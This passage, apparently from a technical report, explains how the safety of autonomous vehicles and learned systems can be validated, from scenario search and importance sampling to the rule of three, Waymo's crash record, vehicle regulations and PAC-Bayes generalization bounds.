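probability that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of encounters so far).

The reasoning is that any encounter in the record could equally well have come last, and if its type was seen only once, it would then have been new. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters and seen 20 types exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. A related formula, which the statistician Anne Chao developed for counting animal species, estimates the smallest plausible number of missing types. It divides the square of the number of types seen once by twice the number seen twice. If the fleet has seen 8 types twice, at least 20²/16 = 25 types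 are probably missing.

These estimates assume that the fleet samples the same traffic that the vehicles will later meet. They also depend on what counts as a type. If an engineer treats "cyclist" as one type, the list may look complete, but dividing cyclists into those with trailers, those riding at night and so on will show many gaps. Even if the chance of meeting something new is only 0.2%, those encounters can still account for most of the danger, because developers have had no opportunity to prepare the car for them.

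The industry standard ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, for instance through long fleet tests on real roads (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025). The same paper, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviews ways to reduce this driving and finds none that could fully replace it.

Another option is to describe all traffic with one general scenario. Zhou and colleagues use a road with three lanes and the six road users nearest to the car. They treat a pedestrian crossing the road as an agent that changes lanes without moving forward, and a red light as a stationary vehicle. A new scenario begins when a different road user becomes one of the nearest six. This keeps the number of dimensions manageable, but it assumes only the nearest road users matter and every important situation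 fits the description.

### Searching for dangerous scenarios

Most research aims instead to find failures quickly. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies on two questions that practitioners at a carmaker rated as most important: how to test cars in which a single learned system turns sensor data into driving, and how to argue that such testing is complete. Of the 17 relevant papers it found, 16 generate critical scenarios and only one deals with completeness.

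A typical search simulates a batch of concrete scenarios and scores each by how close the car came to a crash. It keeps the most dangerous ones, combines and slightly alters their parameters, and simulates the new batch. After many rounds, the scenarios concentrate around situations the car handles badly. One method in the review, EpiTESTER, also freezes the parameters that seem to matter least, which leaves fewer to search. Other methods train an opponent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In one, a simulated pedestrian earns rewards for getting hit by the car.

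CCTest, another method in the review, uses braking distances and accelerations to compute the hardest situations that a car could still handle, because a crash that no driver could have avoided is of little use to a developer. Practitioners rated this approach highly because differences between versions of a system are clearest near the limits of what is possible. They were more sceptical of methods that change individual pixels, since a real camera might never record such an image. But they took seriously a method that prints a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt, because they had seen cars fail to detect pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background.

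Searching for scenarios in which the car fails helps developers fix those failures, but it doesn't show how often the car would fail in use. If a search produces 100 crashes in 1,000 runs, the crash rate in traffic could be one in a hundred or one in a billion, because the scenarios were selected for their danger. If it finds no crashes, the car may be safe, or the search may have missed the scenarios in which it crashes. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish between microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, and macroscopic risk, the average rate of harm in traffic. A search gives information about microscopic risk, but not the limit on macroscopic risk that a statistical certificate needs.

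### From dangerous scenarios to a failure rate

Importance sampling can use scenario tests to estimate R, the probability of failure in normal traffic. Let D(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal traffic, and Q(x) its probability in the test. The tester chooses Q so that dangerous scenarios are common, and weights each failure by D(x)/Q(x). The sum of these weights, divided by the number of runs, estimates R.

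Suppose that very tight cut-ins make up one in 100,000 encounters, and that the car crashes in half of them and in no other encounters. R is then 5 in a million. A tester who draws encounters from normal traffic needs about 50 million runs to see 250 crashes. If half of the encounters in the test are tight cut-ins, 1,000 runs are enough. Each crash then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.00002/1,000, which is again 5 in a million. The standard error is about 6% with either method.

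Suppose the car also crashes every time it meets a certain kind of debris, which appears in a further 1 in 100,000 encounters. The true R is then 15 in a million. The tester doesn't know about this weakness, and the debris appears in only one in a million test runs. In 999 out of 1,000 repetitions of the test, no debris appears, and the estimate stays at about 5 in a million. In the other one, it appears once with a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 100. The average over all repetitions is correct, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But nearly every test gives about a third of the true R, and the tester can't detect the error from the data.

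Importance sampling is therefore fast and reliable only if the tester already knows roughly where all the important failures are. The tester also needs to know D.

The best-known application to cars is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and used weights to convert the results back to normal traffic. Critical moments are so rare in ordinary driving that a learning program gets almost no useful feedback, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which made the data "dense". They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while feeding simulated traffic to its computer. The method estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

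The estimated crash rate still depends on a model of how people normally drive, which Feng and colleagues built from recorded driving. Zhou and colleagues point out that such data are expensive and hard to collect for every kind of driving behaviour. They propose instead measuring the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous, without considering how likely each one is. They argue that for very safe cars this share ranks competing systems in about the same order as the crash rate would, though it does not give the crash rate itself.

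Another approach, subset simulation, splits one rare event into several more common ones. A failure probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The tester simulates normal traffic, keeps the most dangerous tenth of the runs, generates variations of them, keeps the most dangerous tenth of those, and so on. Six stages with 10,000 runs each can give an estimate about as precise as 100 million ordinary runs. In one of the studies in the review, Ji and colleagues (2025) combined this method with a traffic model based on real car-following data.

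Subset simulation only works if near misses lead towards the failures. If a car drives perfectly until one particular image makes it brake hard, the tester has no near misses to follow. This is the same problem as the hidden peak in the grid argument. The practitioners in the review already use such methods, but said the large number of dimensions in real scenarios limits these methods.

### How companies decide that they have tested enough

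*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao et al., 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. None reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. They use requirements, coverage figures, crash counts, certification tests and comparisons with human drivers. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when these are inconclusive, and two mentioned limits on time and resources. Some companies also wait until the car's behaviour stays consistent over a certain mileage, although one interviewee said it was hard to know how much road testing is enough.

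The nine people were a small sample, and the researchers found seven of them through existing contacts, but the 21 practitioners in the study by Song, Nouri and colleagues had similar problems. They considered the one paper on completeness highly relevant. Its method is to collect real examples of manoeuvres such as lane changes, learn how their parameters vary together and generate plausible variations. The method left open what level of coverage to aim for, what level is achievable, how to measure it and what that coverage would imply about safety.

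### What vehicle rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and the other text is a technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the technical regulation, lists its main requirements: a safety management system, tests (in simulation, on tracks and on real roads), a safety case, and monitoring after vehicles enter service.

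Neither text sets a required level of scenario coverage. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft technical regulation does not prescribe a single performance figure. Proposed guidance for Regulation No. 185, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would let the authority point out scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. The completeness of the scenario list would then depend partly on which scenarios the authority's experts think of.

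The EU's 2022 regulation is more specific and includes a minimum set of scenarios, such as cut-ins, crossing pedestrians, turns and motorway exits, many of them with numerical limits. Manufacturers must add scenarios for "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" in the vehicle's operational design domain and document how they generated them. The parameters should not be limited to previously recorded values. The authority checks whether the tests provide "reasonable coverage", and assessors may set minimum coverage thresholds, but the regulation gives no numbers for these.

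It does suggest that manufacturers aim for an overall risk of at most 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. That is one death in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous driving. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it, but they need evidence that the vehicle meets the target before it goes on sale.

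## Statistical guarantees: a cost set by rarity instead of dimension

A tester can check whether a system meets a failure-rate limit, such as the EU's suggested 10^−7 deaths per hour, without covering every scenario. The tester draws situations at random from normal use and counts how often the system fails. The number of draws needed depends on how rare the failures have to be, not on how many quantities describe a situation.

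### Why the number of inputs drops out

As before, R is the probability that the system fails on an input drawn at random from the distribution D of inputs in use. A tester draws n inputs and writes down 1 for each failure and 0 for each pass. Each result has an average of R and a variance of R(1 − R). If the draws are independent, the variance of their mean is n times smaller, so the share of failures in the sample typically differs from R by about

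√(R(1 − R)/n).

The dimension of the input does not appear in this formula because the tester uses only the 1 or the 0. If a classifier mislabels 10% of photographs in use, a random sample of 10,000 of those photographs estimates that rate with a typical error of 0.3 percentage points, whether each photograph has 3,072 values or 150,528.

This is consistent with the grid argument. Sampling needs far fewer tests because it estimates how often the system fails, which is easier than determining whether it can fail at all. The grid test had to rule out a peak in every one of 10^3072 cells. A random sample will almost certainly miss a peak confined to one cell, but if inputs in use almost never fall in that cell, the peak adds almost nothing to R.

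The cost comes from rarity. For small R, the typical error as a share of R is about 1/√(nR), and nR is the number of failures the tester expects to see. Measuring R to within about 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. That means 10,000 trials if the system fails once in a hundred, and 100 million if it fails once in a million. (Importance sampling needs fewer, if the tester already knows roughly where the failures are.)

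### The rule of three

A tester who sees no failures at all can still put a limit on R. If the failure probability is R, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − R)^n. Let U be the failure probability at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. If R were above U, a clean run of n trials would have had less than a 5% chance. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that R is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

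Higher confidence requires only modestly more trials, with the 3 becoming 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%. Reducing the limit on R has a much larger effect, since a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. This growth is still far slower than the exponential growth of the grid.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, their inputs come from the conditions of use, the system stays the same during and after testing, and somebody recognises every failure. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a case where these assumptions were reasonable. The software had to shut down a nuclear reactor whenever sensor readings required it, and to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. This requirement was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler protection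 system without software. The operating company had a simulator that all parties agreed could produce realistic demands and show whether the software responded correctly. Real demands are far apart in time, so treating them as independent was plausible. For 99% confidence that it met the requirement, the software had to handle 4,603 demands without a failure.

Other systems fit the assumptions less well. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, repeating a test adds no evidence. Running 300 scenarios ten times each therefore counts as 300 trials, not 3,000, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. The limit also rises when observers miss failures. If they notice each failure with probability q, the chance of a clean record is (1 − qR)^n, and the limit is 3/(qn).

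Failures can be hard to recognise even with complete recordings. If a car's safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to find out whether it was necessary. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) also studied records that count a monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed hazards. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

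### What very rare failures cost

For aircraft, the usual requirement for critical functions is at most 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. They considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10^−9 during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long, about 340 years, with no failures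 in any copy.

The amount of testing required depends on the number of inputs rather than the hours of operation, so some slow systems are an exception. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 1.3 years. Flight control systems are not an exception, because they handle ten or more inputs every second.

Software improves as developers find and fix its faults, but extrapolating from that improvement can still imply an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which six stages of debugging reduced a program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes. But the last of those faults would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per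 second.

Cars have a less demanding target. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three gives

3/(1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

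Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is small. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a car that is 20% safer about 43. This difference of 11 is barely larger than chance could plausibly produce. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles. The fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' reliability before they went on sale.

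### Counting other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much that knowledge can help. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor states a degree of belief before the test (the prior) and updates it with the results.

An assessor who starts from ignorance and sees t₀ hours without failure should give the system a chance of

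t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. To expect a billion hours with even odds, the assessor needs a billion hours of testing. Starting with a stronger belief helps, but the belief then carries most of the conclusion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million must essentially believe in the million from the start.

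A good development process is one possible basis for such a belief. But even if a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, an assessor with no other information should give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target, which is far too high for an aircraft.

Redundancy can also make failures rarer, but separately written programs usually don't fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for another. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that two programs each fail on a tenth of these, independently of each other, and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, and both fail on one in 10,000. That is a hundred times more often than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

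Conservative Bayesian inference starts from only those prior beliefs that an assessor can justify with evidence, and finds the worst conclusion consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to Kalra and Paddock's question. The paper's assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. This confidence might come from simulations and a simple backup system that engineers have verified. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability is on death rates just above the human rate, because those take the longest to rule out with a clean record.

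The odds in favour of the safe car therefore start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by roughly e^(pn), where p is the human death rate per mile. The required distance is therefore 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor starts only 10% confident, the odds must grow 171-fold, and the distance rises to 476 million miles. An assessor who starts 95% confident needs no test miles at all, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the evidence behind the prior.

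The method also requires far more miles once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 79 billion miles to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion in Kalra and Paddock's analysis.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. Its published rates and reductions imply approximately these totals:

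| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. Even for serious crashes, of which there were only three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number is 7.75, which is 87% below the human figure.

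The remaining doubt is about the comparison with human drivers. Police never hear of many minor injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and cars of every age. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day. It also acknowledges that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

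An outside study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate for crashes of all kinds was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. With no deaths, Waymo would need 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than the average driver, slightly more than it has driven. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. To show that its death rate is at most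 a tenth of the human rate, it would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman similarly estimates that showing an average of 100 million miles between fatal crashes would take about 300 million miles without a death. He adds that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. A company could therefore match the average death rate partly by using newer cars, so a fair test of the driving software needs a stricter benchmark and more miles.

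The public debate often mixes injuries and deaths. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, also argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, even if the technology proves safer. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply in The Argument, puts Waymo's rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of the human rate. The data support the reply on injuries, at least for the cities where Waymo operates, but Zipper's headline still holds for deaths.

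Waymo obtained this evidence by carrying passengers. When Koopman wrote, Waymo was providing 50,000 paid rides a week. At about five miles per ride, it would have needed 23 years to cover 300 million miles. It now drives millions of miles a week. The statistical case improved because Waymo expanded, and the public bore the risk while the evidence accumulated.

Staged deployment limits this risk. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small fleet and uses its safe operation to justify the next period of driving. At each stage, the company has to predict safety only for a short time ahead, which takes much less evidence than predicting it for the vehicle's whole life.

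### Why each update reopens the question

Waymo's 271 million miles cover many versions of its software. The company says it pools them because splitting the record by version would leave too little data for each, and that pooling is common in research on vehicle safety. The pooled record gives a fair estimate of Waymo's past effect on crashes but does not measure the safety of the version now on the road. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a single version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse. To approve new versions, Waymo relies on a separate safety framework and safety case, not the pooled record.

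Even a small fix to software may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini report in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that the British nuclear industry therefore treated any changed program as a new one, whose reliability had to be proved from scratch.

Even restarting the test after a failure may be too lenient, because a bad system will eventually pass by luck if the developer can repeat the 4,603-demand reactor test as often as necessary. Littlewood and Wright propose basing the length of the next test on when the previous one failed. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must handle 5,635 further demands without a failure. After a failure on the 4,602nd, it must handle only 2,033, because the 4,601 successes before the failure still count as evidence of reliability. They acknowledge that this rule ignores the possibility that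 the repair made the software worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculate what old evidence is worth if the new version is probably, but not certainly, as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles that their assessor required:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

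If the assessor's doubt about the update is 1%, the update needs 19 million miles of driving. With a doubt of 20%, the update needs more miles than the original version did, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that it meets the ambitious safety goal. Driving the old version further would not be enough, because its record contains no evidence about faults the update introduced.

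A change in driving conditions has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

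### A proven failure rate in place of a proof

He et al. prefer a proven upper bound on the failure rate to a claim that the system is safe in every scenario, and they call this goal provable probabilistic safety. They suggest using a verifier to prove that the system is safe in one set of scenarios and random tests to bound the failure rate in the rest.

Proving safety for most situations could greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a proof covers 99% of the situations that a car meets. To show that the car fails in at most one situation in 10 million, the tester then only has to show that it fails in at most one in 100,000 of the remaining situations. This takes 300,000 trials without a failure instead of 30 million. But no verifier today can prove safety for most of real traffic, and the tester would also have to know that the proof really covers 99% of it.

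He and colleagues expect most of the tests to run in simulation. They prove that the failure rate outside the verified set is below the threshold if the sum of four quantities is:

- the failure rate observed in simulation
- the sampling error
- the error from differences between the simulated and the real system
- the error from differences between the simulated and the real environment

More simulations reduce only the sampling error. Suppose the simulator omits a kind of debris that appears in one encounter in 100,000 and always causes a crash. The environment error is then at least 10^−5, even after a trillion runs. Certifying a failure rate of 10^−7 requires a simulator whose total error in the failure rate is below 10^−7.

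Dimension matters again here because learning a distribution from data generally becomes much harder as dimensions are added, even though sampling from a known one takes no more trials in 3,000 dimensions than in five. He and colleagues acknowledge that the real distribution of scenarios is irregular and high-dimensional, which makes its distance from the simulated one hard to measure. Testing on real roads removes both simulation errors but again requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

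Reliability researchers had noticed this problem earlier. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now whether the simulated tests were realistic and whether the program that judged the results was correct.

Provable probabilistic safety therefore defines a clear goal, and it is a workable method when failures need not be extremely rare. He et al. mention a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects, which takes 30,000 real trials to demonstrate. For the lower failure rates that cars and aircraft need, the proof depends on a simulator whose accuracy nobody has proved.

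### Setting the acceptable rate by regulation

Someone also has to choose the threshold. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American framework for AI risk states an acceptable failure probability. They propose that a public authority set one for each use, together with the range of inputs it applies to. A developer would have to show by statistical testing that the system's failure probability stays below that threshold, and a failed retest would invalidate the certificate. The proposal separates the political decision about how much risk to accept from the technical work of measuring it.

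The proposed test uses an existing tool called RoMA, which needs no access to the network's weights. It makes many small random changes to one input and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often a wrong answer would exceed a set level of confidence. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs and averages the results.

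Fitting a curve allows RoMA to report failure probabilities far below 3/n, but only by assuming that extreme scores, where failures occur and the sample has little or no data, follow the same curve as ordinary ones. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal distribution does not suit every kind of input. They also cite a comparison on the ACAS Xu networks in which RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. This is encouraging for moderate failure rates, but it does not show that the method is accurate at the one-in-a-billion level that they take from aviation as a model.

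The averaging step also increases the number of samples needed. gRoMA bounds its sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any scores between 0 and 1 but needs about 1.5 million sampled inputs for a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence. A direct test that finds no failures in 3,000 inputs gives an upper bound of 0.001 on the failure rate at the same confidence.

An authority that sets an acceptable failure probability also sets a minimum amount of testing, unless it accepts an assumption about the extremes or other evidence in place of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

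## What learned generalization can guarantee

Every certificate so far has needed something besides the test results, such as a Lipschitz constant, a proof from the network's weights, or a tester who draws inputs at random from normal use. A short argument explains why:

1. The certificate makes a claim about inputs that nobody has tried.
2. Neither a proof from the system's internals nor any assumption connects the tried inputs to the untried ones.
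3. Therefore, nothing follows about the untried inputs.

Anyone who wants to certify a system has to make one of the first two statements false.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem supports the conclusion that tests alone cannot show that a system is safe on untried inputs. Suppose a system has a finite number of possible inputs and is either safe or unsafe on each. A tester tries all but k of them and finds no failures. There are 2^k possible systems consistent with these results, one for each way of filling in the untried inputs, and any particular untried input is safe in exactly half of them. Only one of these systems is safe on every input, which is one in four when two inputs are untried and about one in 10^30 when 100 are.

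If all possible systems are equally likely beforehand, test results carry no information about untried inputs, whether the tests pass or fail. On average, no method of predicting the results on those inputs is right more than half the time. David Wolpert proved a general version of this for learning algorithms in 1996.

Real systems have structure, so nobody considers all systems equally likely. But relying on that structure is an assumption, which the second statement rules out. Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* describes how engineers build such knowledge into a network. For example, an object in a picture remains the same object when turned or shifted, so a designer can exclude every network whose answer would change.

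### Ways around the argument

The first statement is false if the tester has tried every input, as with the program that reads one 32-bit number. An engineer can also achieve this by adding a gate that passes only tested inputs to the system and sends the rest to a fallback. This is practical for a few sensor readings rounded to a grid, but for a language model it would block nearly every prompt. Even a complete test covers only past runs, so the tester still assumes that the same input will produce the same output next time.

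A verifier's proof makes the second statement false, because it covers untried inputs without inferring anything from tests. Applying the proof to a real aircraft still requires assuming that the processor adds correctly and the sensors stay within their ranges. The evidence for these assumptions is generalized from physics and the past behaviour of similar hardware, so no certificate for a real machine avoids generalization completely. The certifier can still choose a much safer generalization. We have far more reason to expect a processor that has added correctly trillions of times to do so tomorrow than to expect a network that was right about 10,000 photographs to be right about the next one.

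Random sampling also makes the second statement false, and it requires no assumption about the system, only about how the inputs reach the tester. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. If 10,000 random inputs all pass, nearly all of the possible systems that fit the record still fail on about half of the untried inputs. But a system that fails on half its inputs has only a 1 in 2^10,000 chance of passing 10,000 random tests, and the confidence level already allows for such unlikely results. A tester who believed that all possible systems were equally likely would have to attribute every clean record to chance.

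### A bound for one finished model

A generalization bound is a limit on how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the inputs in a sample. The simplest one uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let R be the true failure probability of a model, and let R̂ be the share of failures among n independent random inputs. If the developer fixed the model before the test, then

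Pr[ R − R̂ ≥ ε ] ≤ e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05. With 10,000 held-out inputs, which are inputs that played no part in training, this gives

ε = √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.012.

A classifier that mislabels 10% of 10,000 held-out photographs therefore has a true error of at most 11.2%, with 95% confidence. The number of weights does not matter. (If the classifier made no mistakes at all, the rule of three would give a much lower limit of 0.03%.)

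The bound fails if the developer uses the test to choose the model. When 1,000 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best will typically get about 66 right, although each would get about half of any new questions right.

To correct for the choice, the tester gives each of the 1,000 candidates a thousandth of the permitted 5% chance of error. The term ln 20 becomes ln 20,000, and the gap for 10,000 photographs grows from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. With a million candidates it would be 2.9 points, so the gap grows slowly with the number of candidates. The correction works as long as the developer lists all the candidates before the test, so it does not cover a model that somebody has adjusted after looking at its test errors.

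### A bound for every model that training could have produced

Developers usually have many more training examples than test examples and would like to use those as evidence. But training is itself a choice from an enormous number of candidates. A network with one million weights of 32 bits each could be any of 2^32,000,000 models. If a developer trains it on 50,000 examples, the same correction gives a gap of

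√((32,000,000 · ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 · 50,000)) ≈ 15.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 15 is correct but useless, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. Reducing the gap to just below 1 would take about 11 million examples, and to 0.05, 4.4 billion.

Condurache derives a related bound for models that make no mistakes on the training data. A model whose error is above ε gets m random examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. Multiplying this by the number of candidates, |H|, leads to a limit on the error of

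(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With a single candidate and 95% confidence, this is the rule of three. With 2^32,000,000 candidates and 50,000 examples, it is about 444.

If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many candidates, so counting them doesn't work. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. The resulting bound is still no use for large networks. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks can fit 50,000 training pictures perfectly even when the labels are random. If a family of models can fit any labels, a perfect fit to the real ones is no evidence of how well a model will label new pictures.

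Yet networks trained on the real labels do well on new pictures. The bound is vacuous because it has to hold for every model in the family, including those that memorise, however likely or unlikely training is to produce each one.

### Charging less for simple models

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") let the developer treat models unequally. Before seeing the data, the developer gives each possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Each model then receives a share P(h) of the permitted chance of error. The term ln(1/P(h)) replaces the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a model that the developer considered plausible from the start has a small gap.

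Compression is a convenient way to set the weights. The developer chooses a file format in advance and gives a model that takes up C bits a weight of 2^−C. With n training examples, every model then satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + √((C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

with confidence 1 − δ. For 50,000 examples, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a gap of 8 percentage points. The bound is small only if training happens to find a model that is both accurate and compressible, which is an observation about the result and not an assumption about the world.

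The general PAC-Bayes bound covers a random mixture of models and loosens as that mixture gets further from the original weights P. The bound is tighter for networks whose weights can vary a little without harming the results, because the mixture can then be broad.

Language models have billions of weights, so they need drastic compression. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, achieved this by counting only the change from an existing model. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, and trained it further on problems whose answers a program can check. They first trained a "teacher" with plenty of freedom to change, then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The bound remains valid because it depends on the final model and not on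 how the developers found it. On average, the student's change was nearly 15,000 times more compressible than the teacher's. The gaps in the results imply that the student's change takes up roughly one kilobyte.

Zhu and colleagues ran tests in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. With 95% confidence in each area, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Without the extreme compression, the bounds for this model were vacuous in every area.

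This is a real advance for a model of that size, but the guarantee may not strictly hold for mathematics. The theorem requires that the starting model not depend on the training problems. The mathematics problems come from a collection that has been online since 2024, so Qwen3.5-4B may already have been trained on some of them.

A fresh test set would also have given a tighter result. In three of the four areas, the term that accounts for training contributes 7 to 8 percentage points of the gap. Testing the finished student on 4,096 fresh problems would reduce the gap to 1.9 points, because the student would then count as a single model fixed in advance. Reaching a gap of 0.1 points would take about 2.8 billion training problems for a one-kilobyte change, compared with 1.5 million test problems. PAC-Bayes bounds help explain why large networks generalize, and they let a developer use all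 the data for training, but for certification, new test data nearly always give a tighter guarantee for the same number of problems.

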